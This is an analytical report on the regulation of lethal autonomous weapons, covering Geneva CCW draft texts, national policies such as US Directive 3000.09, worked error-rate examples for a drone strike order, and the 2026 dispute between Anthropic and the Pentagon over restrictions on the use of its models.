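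Deactivation is valuable mostly because the commander may learn something new. A commander who recalls the drones after their first wrong strike would still see an average of 0.84 wrong strikes a night and about 1.7 correct ones, so this works much like a cap. Recalling them because refugees have started to cross the field would prevent mistakes that no limit in the original order anticipated. The draft's wording is weak because it accepts a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism in place of a way for people to stop the weapon. Drones with a timer and no radio could therefore pass, even though the commander couldn't recall them after learning about the refugees.

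| Limit in the market field | Correct strikes | Wrong strikes | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 1.8 | 33% |
| At most three strikes | About 2 | About 1 | About a third |
| Half the duration, with steady traffic | 1.8 | 0.9 | 33% |
| Recall after the first wrong strike | 1.7 | 0.8 | About a third |
| End before the market traffic | 2.4 | 0.3 | 11% |
| Tracked vehicles only | 1.8 | 0.2 | 9% |
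| Market road excluded | 3.6 | 0.3 | 8% |

The limits in the upper rows reduce the number of military and civilian vehicles the drones strike by about the same proportion, so they reduce the damage but not the share of strikes that are mistakes. To reduce that share, someone has to know how civilian traffic differs from military traffic in its routes, timing or appearance.

A well-chosen limit can prevent more wrong strikes than a person approving each strike. On the rough estimate from the aircraft experiment, an approver as good as the West Point cadets would let through about 0.6 wrong strikes a night in this field. Excluding the road would let through 0.3 and needs no radio link. An army could also use both, and if the approver again missed 31% of the drones' mistakes, about 0.1 wrong strikes a night would remain, or one every eleven nights.

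### Maps that set the permitted autonomy

An army with many drones and a moving front could not write such limits separately for every order. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), a post by Michael Carey on the law-of-war blog of West Point's Lieber Institute, proposes putting them on a map. Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, considers human approval of each strike "effectively dead" after the war in Ukraine, because it requires a working link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare. Carey therefore argues that human responsibility should attach to decisions that a commander can still make carefully.

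Under the proposal, commanders and their staff would divide the operating area into cells and classify the risk in each. Each cell would have a limit on autonomy for a set period. Each weapon would also have a certified rating for each of its programs, which specify the classes of target it may engage and the rules it follows. In a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, a drone with a sufficient rating could select and strike targets by itself. In a cell with a hospital, only a drone with a higher rating could do so, and other drones would need direct human control.

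The drone carries the map from launch and changes its mode when it crosses a line or at a set time. It doesn't need a message to do this, so jamming doesn't prevent the change. Armies already use similar measures, such as no-fire areas and kill boxes, which are blocks of territory where aircraft may attack during set hours. Carey would also have them specify how much autonomy is permitted.

In the market field, the commander could require approval for attacks on the market road and let the drones act alone elsewhere. That is better than excluding the road altogether, because the drones could still attack army trucks there, with approval, as long as the link worked.

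When the map's period expires, the drone drops to its most restrictive mode until someone loads a new designation. For a drone without a link, that presumably means holding fire. But if civilians enter a cell marked as empty of civilians before the period expires, the drone cannot detect the change and keeps striking there with full authority.

On the night of the refugees, a map that opened the convoy field to strikes from midnight until six would have let the drones hit about three of the refugees' vehicles. A one-hour map would have expired as the refugees arrived, after the drones had destroyed about 22 of the army's 30 vehicles. The one-hour limit works well here because most of the army's trucks came early. If the trucks had been spread over the whole night and the enemy had jammed the link, the drones would have destroyed only about five before the map expired. A commander who expects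 jamming therefore has a reason to choose long periods, even though the situation is most likely to change during them. A schedule loaded before launch can close the road to strikes for the Thursday market, but not in response to shelling that nobody predicted.

A drone that loses satellite navigation estimates its position from its own motion, and the estimate drifts. Carey points out that engineers can measure the drift and refuse to certify a drone whose error is too large for a cell. That protects civilians but makes small cells less useful. If the excluded strip is 5 kilometres long and 200 metres wide, and a drone's position may be wrong by 300 metres, planners have to add 300 metres on each side. The strip then covers 4 square kilometres, a fifth of the field, instead of 1.

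Drawing these maps also takes work. With cells 500 metres square and a new designation every hour, the convoy field needs 80 × 6 = 480 designations for one night. Carey expects AI to become better than people at classifying cells and would welcome machine-drafted maps if people make the final decision. At 20 seconds each, reviewing 480 designations would take 2 hours and 40 minutes. The review could easily become the hurried approval that Carey criticises, though staff could do it before the battle, and many cells would not change from hour to hour.

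Carey's best argument is about accountability. Each boundary has an author, a time and an expiry date, so investigators can ask whether the classification was right when somebody made it. They could not easily ask that about the drones near Bakhmut. But wrong or outdated intelligence can make the map wrong. If the press accounts of Minab are right, old images contributed to the strike on the school, and staff who drew cells from the same images would have made the same mistake. Carey concedes that the hard part is classifying the cells correctly and updating them during the battle.

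### Three versions of the Geneva text

The limits in the December draft are important for the Geneva talks because they gave some content to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which means little without them. The phrase sensibly lets the amount of control vary with the situation, since a weapon at sea needs less supervision than one near a market, but it doesn't settle who decides how much control a situation requires.

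The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated a new version on 7 July 2026 as part of a draft report. Human Rights Watch's statement to the group's last session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), shows that paragraph 36 kept the December limits. According to the statement, only a human could change the system's target and mission parameters, which seems stricter than the December rule against significant changes. The July draft also added a requirement that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

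The December draft would have limited these weapons to a defined perimeter and to "military objects", a term that, read literally, also ruled out using them against people. The July draft no longer contained this restriction. The ICRC regretted the loss in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) but still judged the July draft a strong and sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

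It was unclear until the last day whether the group would agree on anything. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported on 4 September that US and Russian opposition might prevent agreement. The group adopted its report that night. The Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement the next day, before the UN had published the text, according to *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

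Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, relays a Washington Post investigation based on anonymous sources, who said that American and Russian diplomats intensively rewrote the Geneva text over the last 15 hours. They did so in a closed meeting, with the cameras off and observers outside. Each of the two countries had about ten legal experts, nearly twice as many people as other delegations brought, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. The rewritten text dropped the requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" way, the requirement for human review before an attack on targets that AI had selected, and ethical considerations. The US State Department, the Russian foreign ministry and the UN did not answer the newspaper's questions.

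The deleted rule probably did not require a person to approve each strike, although the phrase "human review" suggests that it did, because the drafts regulated weapons that by definition strike without human intervention. The most likely candidate is the clause that required a human to assess whether the use of the weapon met legal obligations. The December version of that clause concerned the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets, and a commander could arguably have satisfied it at midnight.

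Public statements support parts of this account. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records what several governments found lacking. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted that ethical considerations were absent, as were measures on how to apply human judgement and control in practice. France listed several gaps, including limits on a system's ability to change its mission parameters and legal reviews of modified systems. None of them publicly blamed the United States or Russia, and none mentioned the phrase "predictable and reliable".

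| | December 2025 | July 2026 | Adopted 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgement and control | Yes | Yes | Yes, though delegates described it as "control and human judgment" |
| Ban if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Yes | Yes | Probably, since the paragraph was still there that afternoon |
| Limits on target types, duration, area and number | Yes | Yes | Delegates' accounts do not settle it |
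| Timely deactivation | Yes | Yes | Delegates' accounts do not settle it |
| No major change of mission parameters by the system | Yes | Yes, only a human may change them | No, according to France |
| Legal assessment by a human | Yes | Yes | Reportedly removed |
| Ethical considerations | Yes | Yes | No, according to Panama and the Washington Post |
| Predictable and reliable | No | Yes | Reportedly removed |
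| Military objects only | Yes | No | No report of its return |

Delegates may have dropped the limit on mission parameters very late. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye still put on record on the afternoon of 4 September that it understood paragraph 36(d) to allow autonomous functions within parameters that a human had authorised. If that paragraph was the rule on changing parameters, delegates dropped it between then and the adoption. This would be a serious loss for the thirty drones, because without that rule the commander cannot rely on any of the other limits.

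The word order in the table's top row also matters. On 1 September Human Rights Watch urged delegates to put "human" before both "judgment" and "control". A week after the adoption, the chair and the American delegate both spoke of "control and human judgment". Read literally, that phrase requires only the judgment to be human, so a boundary in the drone's software could count as control. France, however, maintained that under the report humans exercise control over these systems. Italy added that they may do so directly or indirectly. A commander who gave the order at midnight and went to bed could claim to have exercised control indirectly.

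Supporters of a treaty gained something from the September report, which set out prohibitions as well as regulations. The chair also put on record that a category of targets is not a "specific group of targets" if the system chooses among them, so the drones over the valley fall under the Geneva definition. The American delegate praised the paragraphs on control as critical advances. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) expressed disappointment but described the report as a sufficient foundation for negotiations. That seems fair as long as negotiators can restore what the experts deleted. If they treat the September text as the most that everyone can accept, the commander would not be able to tell from it whether to exclude the road.

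### The Red Cross's two additions

In its working paper, the ICRC proposed two rules that would go beyond existing law. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that are triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, or whose target profile represents people. The wording follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning such mines. The other would limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

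The case for the ban on targeting people rests on three risks. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded, sick or surrendering soldiers. It also thinks police forces might use them once armies have them, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals could also acquire them.

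The drones in the reported Bakhmut test attacked whatever they found, so the ban would clearly cover them. It would not cover the thirty drones, because their target profile represents vehicles, so the crew of an army truck would be no safer. The distinction reflects the ICRC's main concern, which is mistakes, though an army could object that it is arbitrary because soldiers are killed either way. A soldier on foot is much harder to tell from a civilian, or from someone trying to surrender, than a tank is from a tractor.

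Restricting targets to objects that are military by nature addresses the problem of objects whose status changes, such as a baker's van that returns from military use to carrying bread. An enemy could exploit the rule by moving its troops in ordinary pickups, which the drones would not be allowed to attack. That is a real military disadvantage, though ordinary pickups are also the vehicles that are hardest to identify as military or civilian using a target profile.

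However, this rule would prevent few of the wrong strikes at the market field, because the drones there already look only for army vehicles. Their 1.8 wrong strikes a night come from misidentifying targets. It would still be necessary to exclude the road or shorten the order.

After the September report, the ICRC returned to its proposed ban on targeting people in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on its law blog on 3 December.

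### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The September report recommended that the CCW's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November, endorse the experts' text and decide by consensus how to continue. The main dispute was whether to start negotiating a treaty.

Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed a mandate in October. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that it provided for a draft protocol by 2028, with fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years. A group of seven countries had wanted to finish in 2027. Schialer's proposal allowed thirty days in total, and the experts had already spent at least that long on their list of elements.

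Many governments wanted a treaty. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published halfway through the Review Conference, gave a higher count of treaty supporters than in August. These figures measure different things, since voting for a resolution commits a government to much less than being ready to negotiate on a particular text. The 98 states also can't be treated as three quarters of the convention's 128 parties, because the campaign's August count included states outside the convention.

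The majority could not outvote the states that objected. According to Magnus Løvold, who favours a treaty, Russia blocked the agenda on the opening Monday. His *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the mandate then weakened. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term few delegates could explain, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by half past three.

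States agreed on 21 November to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with 2028 as the target date, but left its legal force undecided. It can become a binding protocol only if a later meeting agrees by consensus, so any opposing state can still block that. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to American and Russian opposition.

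The opponents had given various reasons in September. Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies to these weapons, that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. It agreed that human control is important but wanted each state to choose its forms. The United States wanted more time to work out how existing law applies, and called for technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. India warned against stigmatising new technology and supported further structured discussions. Türkiye, whose industry makes the Kargu-2, opposed any step towards a binding instrument and said the text should not be read as requiring constant human control.

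The law of war already applies to autonomous weapons, as Russia says, but how it applies to general tasking orders is far from clear. Lawyers still disagree about whether what the drones did that night counts as one attack or 27, and about whether a machine may verify a target. The possibility that autonomous weapons reduce harm is also a weak reason to reject limits, because excluding the market road would prevent five in six of the wrong strikes and, as long as the enemy stays off the road, none of the correct ones. If each state chooses its own form of control, no government can tell from another state's promise whether that state would exclude the road.

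The American request for more time is easier to defend, because questions such as when a software change requires a new legal review are technical and the experts had not settled them. Austria had already argued that, after more than ten years of talks, another mandate for discussion would not settle them. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch gave the Washington Post a less charitable explanation, that the United States prefers voluntary guidelines when it wants to preserve a technological lead.

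Løvold concludes that governments that want binding rules will have to seek them outside the CCW. States did this with anti-personnel mines in 1997. Outside the CCW, no opponent would have a veto, so these governments could adopt the ICRC's two rules and set numerical limits on the duration or area of an order. However, South Africa and South Korea had warned against splitting the talks between forums. A treaty without the United States and Russia would not bind two of the countries that have gone furthest towards using such weapons, but it might still influence what their allies buy and what their own commanders can defend in public.

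## National rules and suppliers' conditions

Without a binding treaty, a commander's own government mostly decides whether the commander may send thirty drones over a field on a single order. The United States has detailed public rules, which allow such an order if senior officials have approved the drones for that kind of mission. British policy seems to allow it too. China and Russia have published diplomatic positions but no rules for commanders, and neither position clearly forbids such an order.

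### The American directive

Directive 3000.09 requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An American government paper from 2018 calls "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level differs between weapons, between kinds of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon. The judgement can be about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require anyone to look at each target.

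The directive does not require approval of each strike, because it sets out how the Pentagon approves weapons that by definition strike without further action by an operator. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the 2015 paper on meaningful human control and later oversaw the directive's 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

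Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They check that the weapon can complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intends, and that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Approval for fielding also requires a legal review and tests under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures.

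The U.S. Department of Defense exempts four groups of weapons from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks by objects such as missiles;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

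The thirty drones fit none of these groups. Giving an operator a veto would not exempt them, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defence, and these drones search for targets to attack.

An approval also covers only certain uses. The drones need a new review if their algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the reviewers approved, and commanders must use them in line with that approval. If the reviewers approved the drones for tank columns in a desert, an order to hunt trucks among farm traffic would probably require a new review. It is less clear whether a new review is needed when the same field has convoys at midnight and market traffic at five.

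The directive sets no maximum error rate. It calls for developers to reduce unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and states that this does not mean minimizing risk by never engaging targets. Reviewers could therefore either accept or reject drones that wrongly strike 5% of civilian vehicles.

Outsiders cannot easily find out what the reviewers have accepted. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked the Pentagon to limit these waivers and noted that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active role in using armed drones. Congress has since required the Pentagon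 to notify lawmakers of every waiver and to report to them each year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

In June 2026 a Pentagon official gave a more reassuring account in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This is wrong if it means that a person approves each strike. It may mean only that a person decides to use the weapon and chooses its mission, but that is also true of the thirty drones, so it is not evidence that a person controls particular strikes.

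### Guidance for the person who gives the order

In an Army War College monograph, Deveraux defends the second meaning, arguing that people always control autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions, and decide when and where to use them. On this view, describing people as in, on or out of the loop is misleading, because the description depends on where one takes the loop to begin.

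Deveraux criticizes the directive for regulating development closely but giving commanders little guidance on use. The monograph proposes four additions. The armed forces would train and certify the staff who plan missions with these weapons. They would specify what a commander must do before releasing one. A checklist would require the staff to set restrictions for each mission. Unintended engagements would be investigated and reported, perhaps in a database like the one for aviation accidents.

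How much people do, and when, would depend on the mission. Deveraux discusses three kinds: hunting critical targets, protecting against attacks such as incoming missiles, and denying terrain to the enemy. Protection has to be fast, so Deveraux treats it as teamwork between people and machines. In hunting missions, the amount of autonomy varies with the threat. Militaries have traditionally used mines to deny terrain, and this is the kind of mission most like the order in the valley, which is meant to keep vehicles from using a piece of land. People who lay a minefield do nearly all their thinking beforehand, and Deveraux would have the drones' commander do the same.

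Deveraux thinks a lawful plan by trained and certified staff already provides the appropriate judgement, and warns against keeping the decision to launch at unnecessarily high levels of command. This makes sense if the commander closest to the field knows most about its traffic. But the claim that people are always in control is too broad, because it would also cover the drones near Bakhmut. Someone designed those drones and chose where to send them, reportedly to destroy anything they found.

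The checklist is more promising than the general claim. If staff planning for the market field had to enter the expected civilian traffic for each hour, they would discover that a third of the strikes were likely to be wrong. They could miss this and launch anyway if they only had to confirm that they had considered civilians. The database would also help, because the 5% error rate comes from tests, and reports from real missions could show that the rate was wrong.

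### The revision that was due in September

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. As of early December, the Pentagon appears not to have published a revision, so the 2023 text presumably still applies.

The memorandum leaves unclear whether the revision will be stricter than the 2023 text. It requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Under a literal reading of that definition, drones that have lost their radio link are not controllable, so a revision based on it could be stricter. But the memorandum's main purpose is to speed up the adoption of AI and remove "unnecessary barriers", which suggests a less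 strict revision.

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and say more about what it requires. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), operators would have to be able to supervise a system and to intervene or stop it. The system would have to record how it selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect data on failures and near misses. The bill would not require a human to authorise each strike, but it would make it hard to approve drones like those described near Bakhmut, which had no link to an operator.

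The draft depends heavily on testing. Liang reports that the Pentagon's office for operational testing would have to ensure that the weapons work as expected, but that this year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. It would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. In the summer it was uncertain whether the Senate's provisions would become law.

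CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* similarly argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. That seems right for general tasking orders. The planning software may determine who is near a truck when a drone strikes it, so reviewers who examined only the drone would miss much of the risk.

The Pentagon is reorganising to field more of these weapons. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, which would spread autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) quotes him as saying that war is changing faster than "the process to support it".

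The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a 30 November memo that sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for sending the president a nominee for commander and 1 October for reaching initial capability. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain affordable uncrewed systems quickly. That mission does not change who must approve an autonomous weapon, but because the command's purpose is to field drones quickly, it will probably send reviewers more requests and have more reason to ask for waivers.

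### Britain and its allies

Britain's stated commitment is stronger than that of the United States. Its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, describes "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement", as quoted by The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website. Under the policy, this involvement can be real-time supervision or the setting of a system's operational parameters. A commander who gives the drones an area, a deadline and a type of target has set their parameters, so a British commander can probably give a general tasking order, even though campaigners coined the phrase "meaningful human control" to restrict such orders.

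As a party to Protocol I, Britain must review whether a new weapon is legal before using it. A later Ministry of Defence rulebook on AI, JSP 936, calls for "appropriate human oversight". Neither that phrase nor the 2022 wording limits how long an order may last or how many civilian vehicles may be in the area.

In November 2026, Iain Overton of the British charity Action on Armed Violence criticised Britain's plans for autonomous targeting. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) raises concerns about human control, civilian casualties and the Ministry's failure to record civilian harm. Such records matter a great deal for general tasking orders. If the drones performed as they did in tests, thirty nights in the convoy field would lead to about 15 wrong strikes. An army that kept no record of civilian harm could not tell whether the real number was 15 or 150, and would have no reason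 to withdraw the drones.

Allies who fight together may also have different standards. The Cove describes an Australian commander who has ninety seconds to authorise a strike that a partner's AI has recommended, and who asks the legal officer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 sets out principles but no operational standard. In practice, according to the article, Australian commanders follow whatever standard the partner has built into the tool. If an ally supplied the thirty drones, its engineers and reviewers would already have decided much of what an Australian order could control.

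### China and Russia

In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva experts, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones. It listed five basic traits of an unacceptable weapon: it is lethal, operates without human intervention or control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately whatever the conditions and targets, and learns from its surroundings, expanding its abilities beyond what people expect.

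If the ban applies only to weapons with all five traits, it would cover almost nothing. The thirty drones are lethal and act without approval, but the commander can recall them while the radio works, they look for particular vehicles, and they do not learn during the mission. Even the Bakhmut drones, as their maker described them, would probably fall outside the ban, since nobody has claimed that they learned new abilities. An army has little use for a weapon with all five traits, since such a weapon might attack its owners.

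Under China's proposal, acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must always remain under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. Drones cut off from their operators by jamming do not meet that condition. They would not count as unacceptable either, because they lack the other traits of that category, and the paper does not settle what a commander may do with them. The paper is a proposal for a treaty, not an order to Chinese forces.

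Russia makes a similar allowance more openly. In its contribution to the UN Secretary-General's 2024 report on autonomous weapons, as in Geneva, it left the forms of human control to each state. It added that direct control is only one form, and that others include limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. Russia also wants a human operator or a higher-level control system to be able to intervene and switch the weapon off. Under that wording, Russia could still describe the thirty drones as under control if software supervised them all night.

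| | May a commander give a general tasking order? | Who must approve the weapon first? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, for uses that the reviewers approved | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman, at each of two stages, unless the deputy secretary waives the review |
| Britain | Probably, because setting parameters can count as human involvement | The state must review its legality, but the policy wording on human control names no approving official |
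| China | Its Geneva paper would allow it if people can suspend the weapon | The Geneva paper does not settle this |
| Russia | Its stated position allows it | Its position leaves this to each state |

In November 2026 the American and Chinese presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement from the talks mentioned the agreement. China's account included only the broader aim of keeping AI "always under human control".

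Two years earlier, the White House had put in writing that both countries would keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise concerns one identifiable decision, while "involved in military decisions" is much vaguer. A commander who gives thirty drones their order at midnight is involved. Without a written text, neither government can hold the other to a stricter reading.

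### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 Anthropic, an AI supplier whose model Claude the military was already using, tried to set a limit that the American government had not set. Hegseth had instructed the Pentagon on 9 January to require AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove its contract's exceptions for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

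Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that even fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI models were not reliable enough to run them. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote the same day that the department had no interest in autonomous weapons without human involvement, but would not let any company dictate its operational decisions.

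Both sides therefore denied wanting a weapon without human involvement, at least for the time being. They disagreed about who should decide, and perhaps also about what "human involvement" means. Under the directive's standard, a person who orders thirty drones into a field has exercised judgement over the use of force. Amodei described fully autonomous weapons as ones that take people out of the loop entirely and automate the selection and engagement of targets. That description could well include the same drones.

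The Cove dates the presidential order that ended Anthropic's federal contract to 27 February. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California issued a preliminary injunction, and on 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington denied Anthropic's emergency request for a stay.

The June memorandum then made the Pentagon's position general policy. The White House directed agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can prevent the use of a military AI system, disable it, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the termination requirement as a rule against companies that repeatedly limit government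 use, and notes that many see it as a response to Anthropic.

The Pentagon has a good argument about authority, because voters can remove a government but not a company's board, and a force with five suppliers could end up with five sets of rules, any of which might change before the next battle. Anthropic also has a good argument, because a developer knows its model's failures better than most customers do and need not sell it for a purpose it considers unsafe. Tests can help show whether a model is reliable enough to choose targets, so the senior review seems a better place than a contract to settle that question. But the public cannot see those reviews, and the office that would test the weapons may lose most of its money. As long as that is so, a supplier's refusal is one of the few outside checks on the Pentagon.

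### Whether a supplier's terms would reach the thirty drones

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's was collapsing, and published a clause that forbids using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The directive does not require approval for each strike, so that clause would not by itself stop a commander from giving thirty drones a general tasking order. Elon Musk's xAI reportedly accepted all lawful uses without such an exception.

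OpenAI also said that it would provide its models only through the cloud and not install them on weapons. This restriction matters more than the clause if the drones need a large model on board to choose targets, but they probably don't, judging by the inexpensive computers on the Russian and Swedish drones. A large model in the cloud could still turn the commander's order into a plan before launch.

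Anthropic's exception is broader, but whether it applies depends on what Claude does. Suppose Claude divides the field into sectors and drafts a plan, an officer approves it, and another company's software finds and strikes the trucks. Claude has then neither selected nor engaged a target, so the exception might not apply, even though the drones strike 27 vehicles without anyone approving any individual strike. The exception would apply much more clearly if Claude kept reassigning the drones during the night and choosing which truck to hit next.

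The exception also allowed software that advises people. NOTUS relays reports that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. If people approved those attacks, even after only a brief look, the attacks did not involve a fully autonomous weapon.

A supplier would find such terms hard to enforce. It might not be able to see what happens on a classified network, and under the June memorandum it may not keep the power to switch its model off. It could train the model to refuse to select targets, but the Pentagon might regard that as preventing use. An army could also avoid a dispute with a supplier by downloading a model with open weights, which the developer cannot take back.
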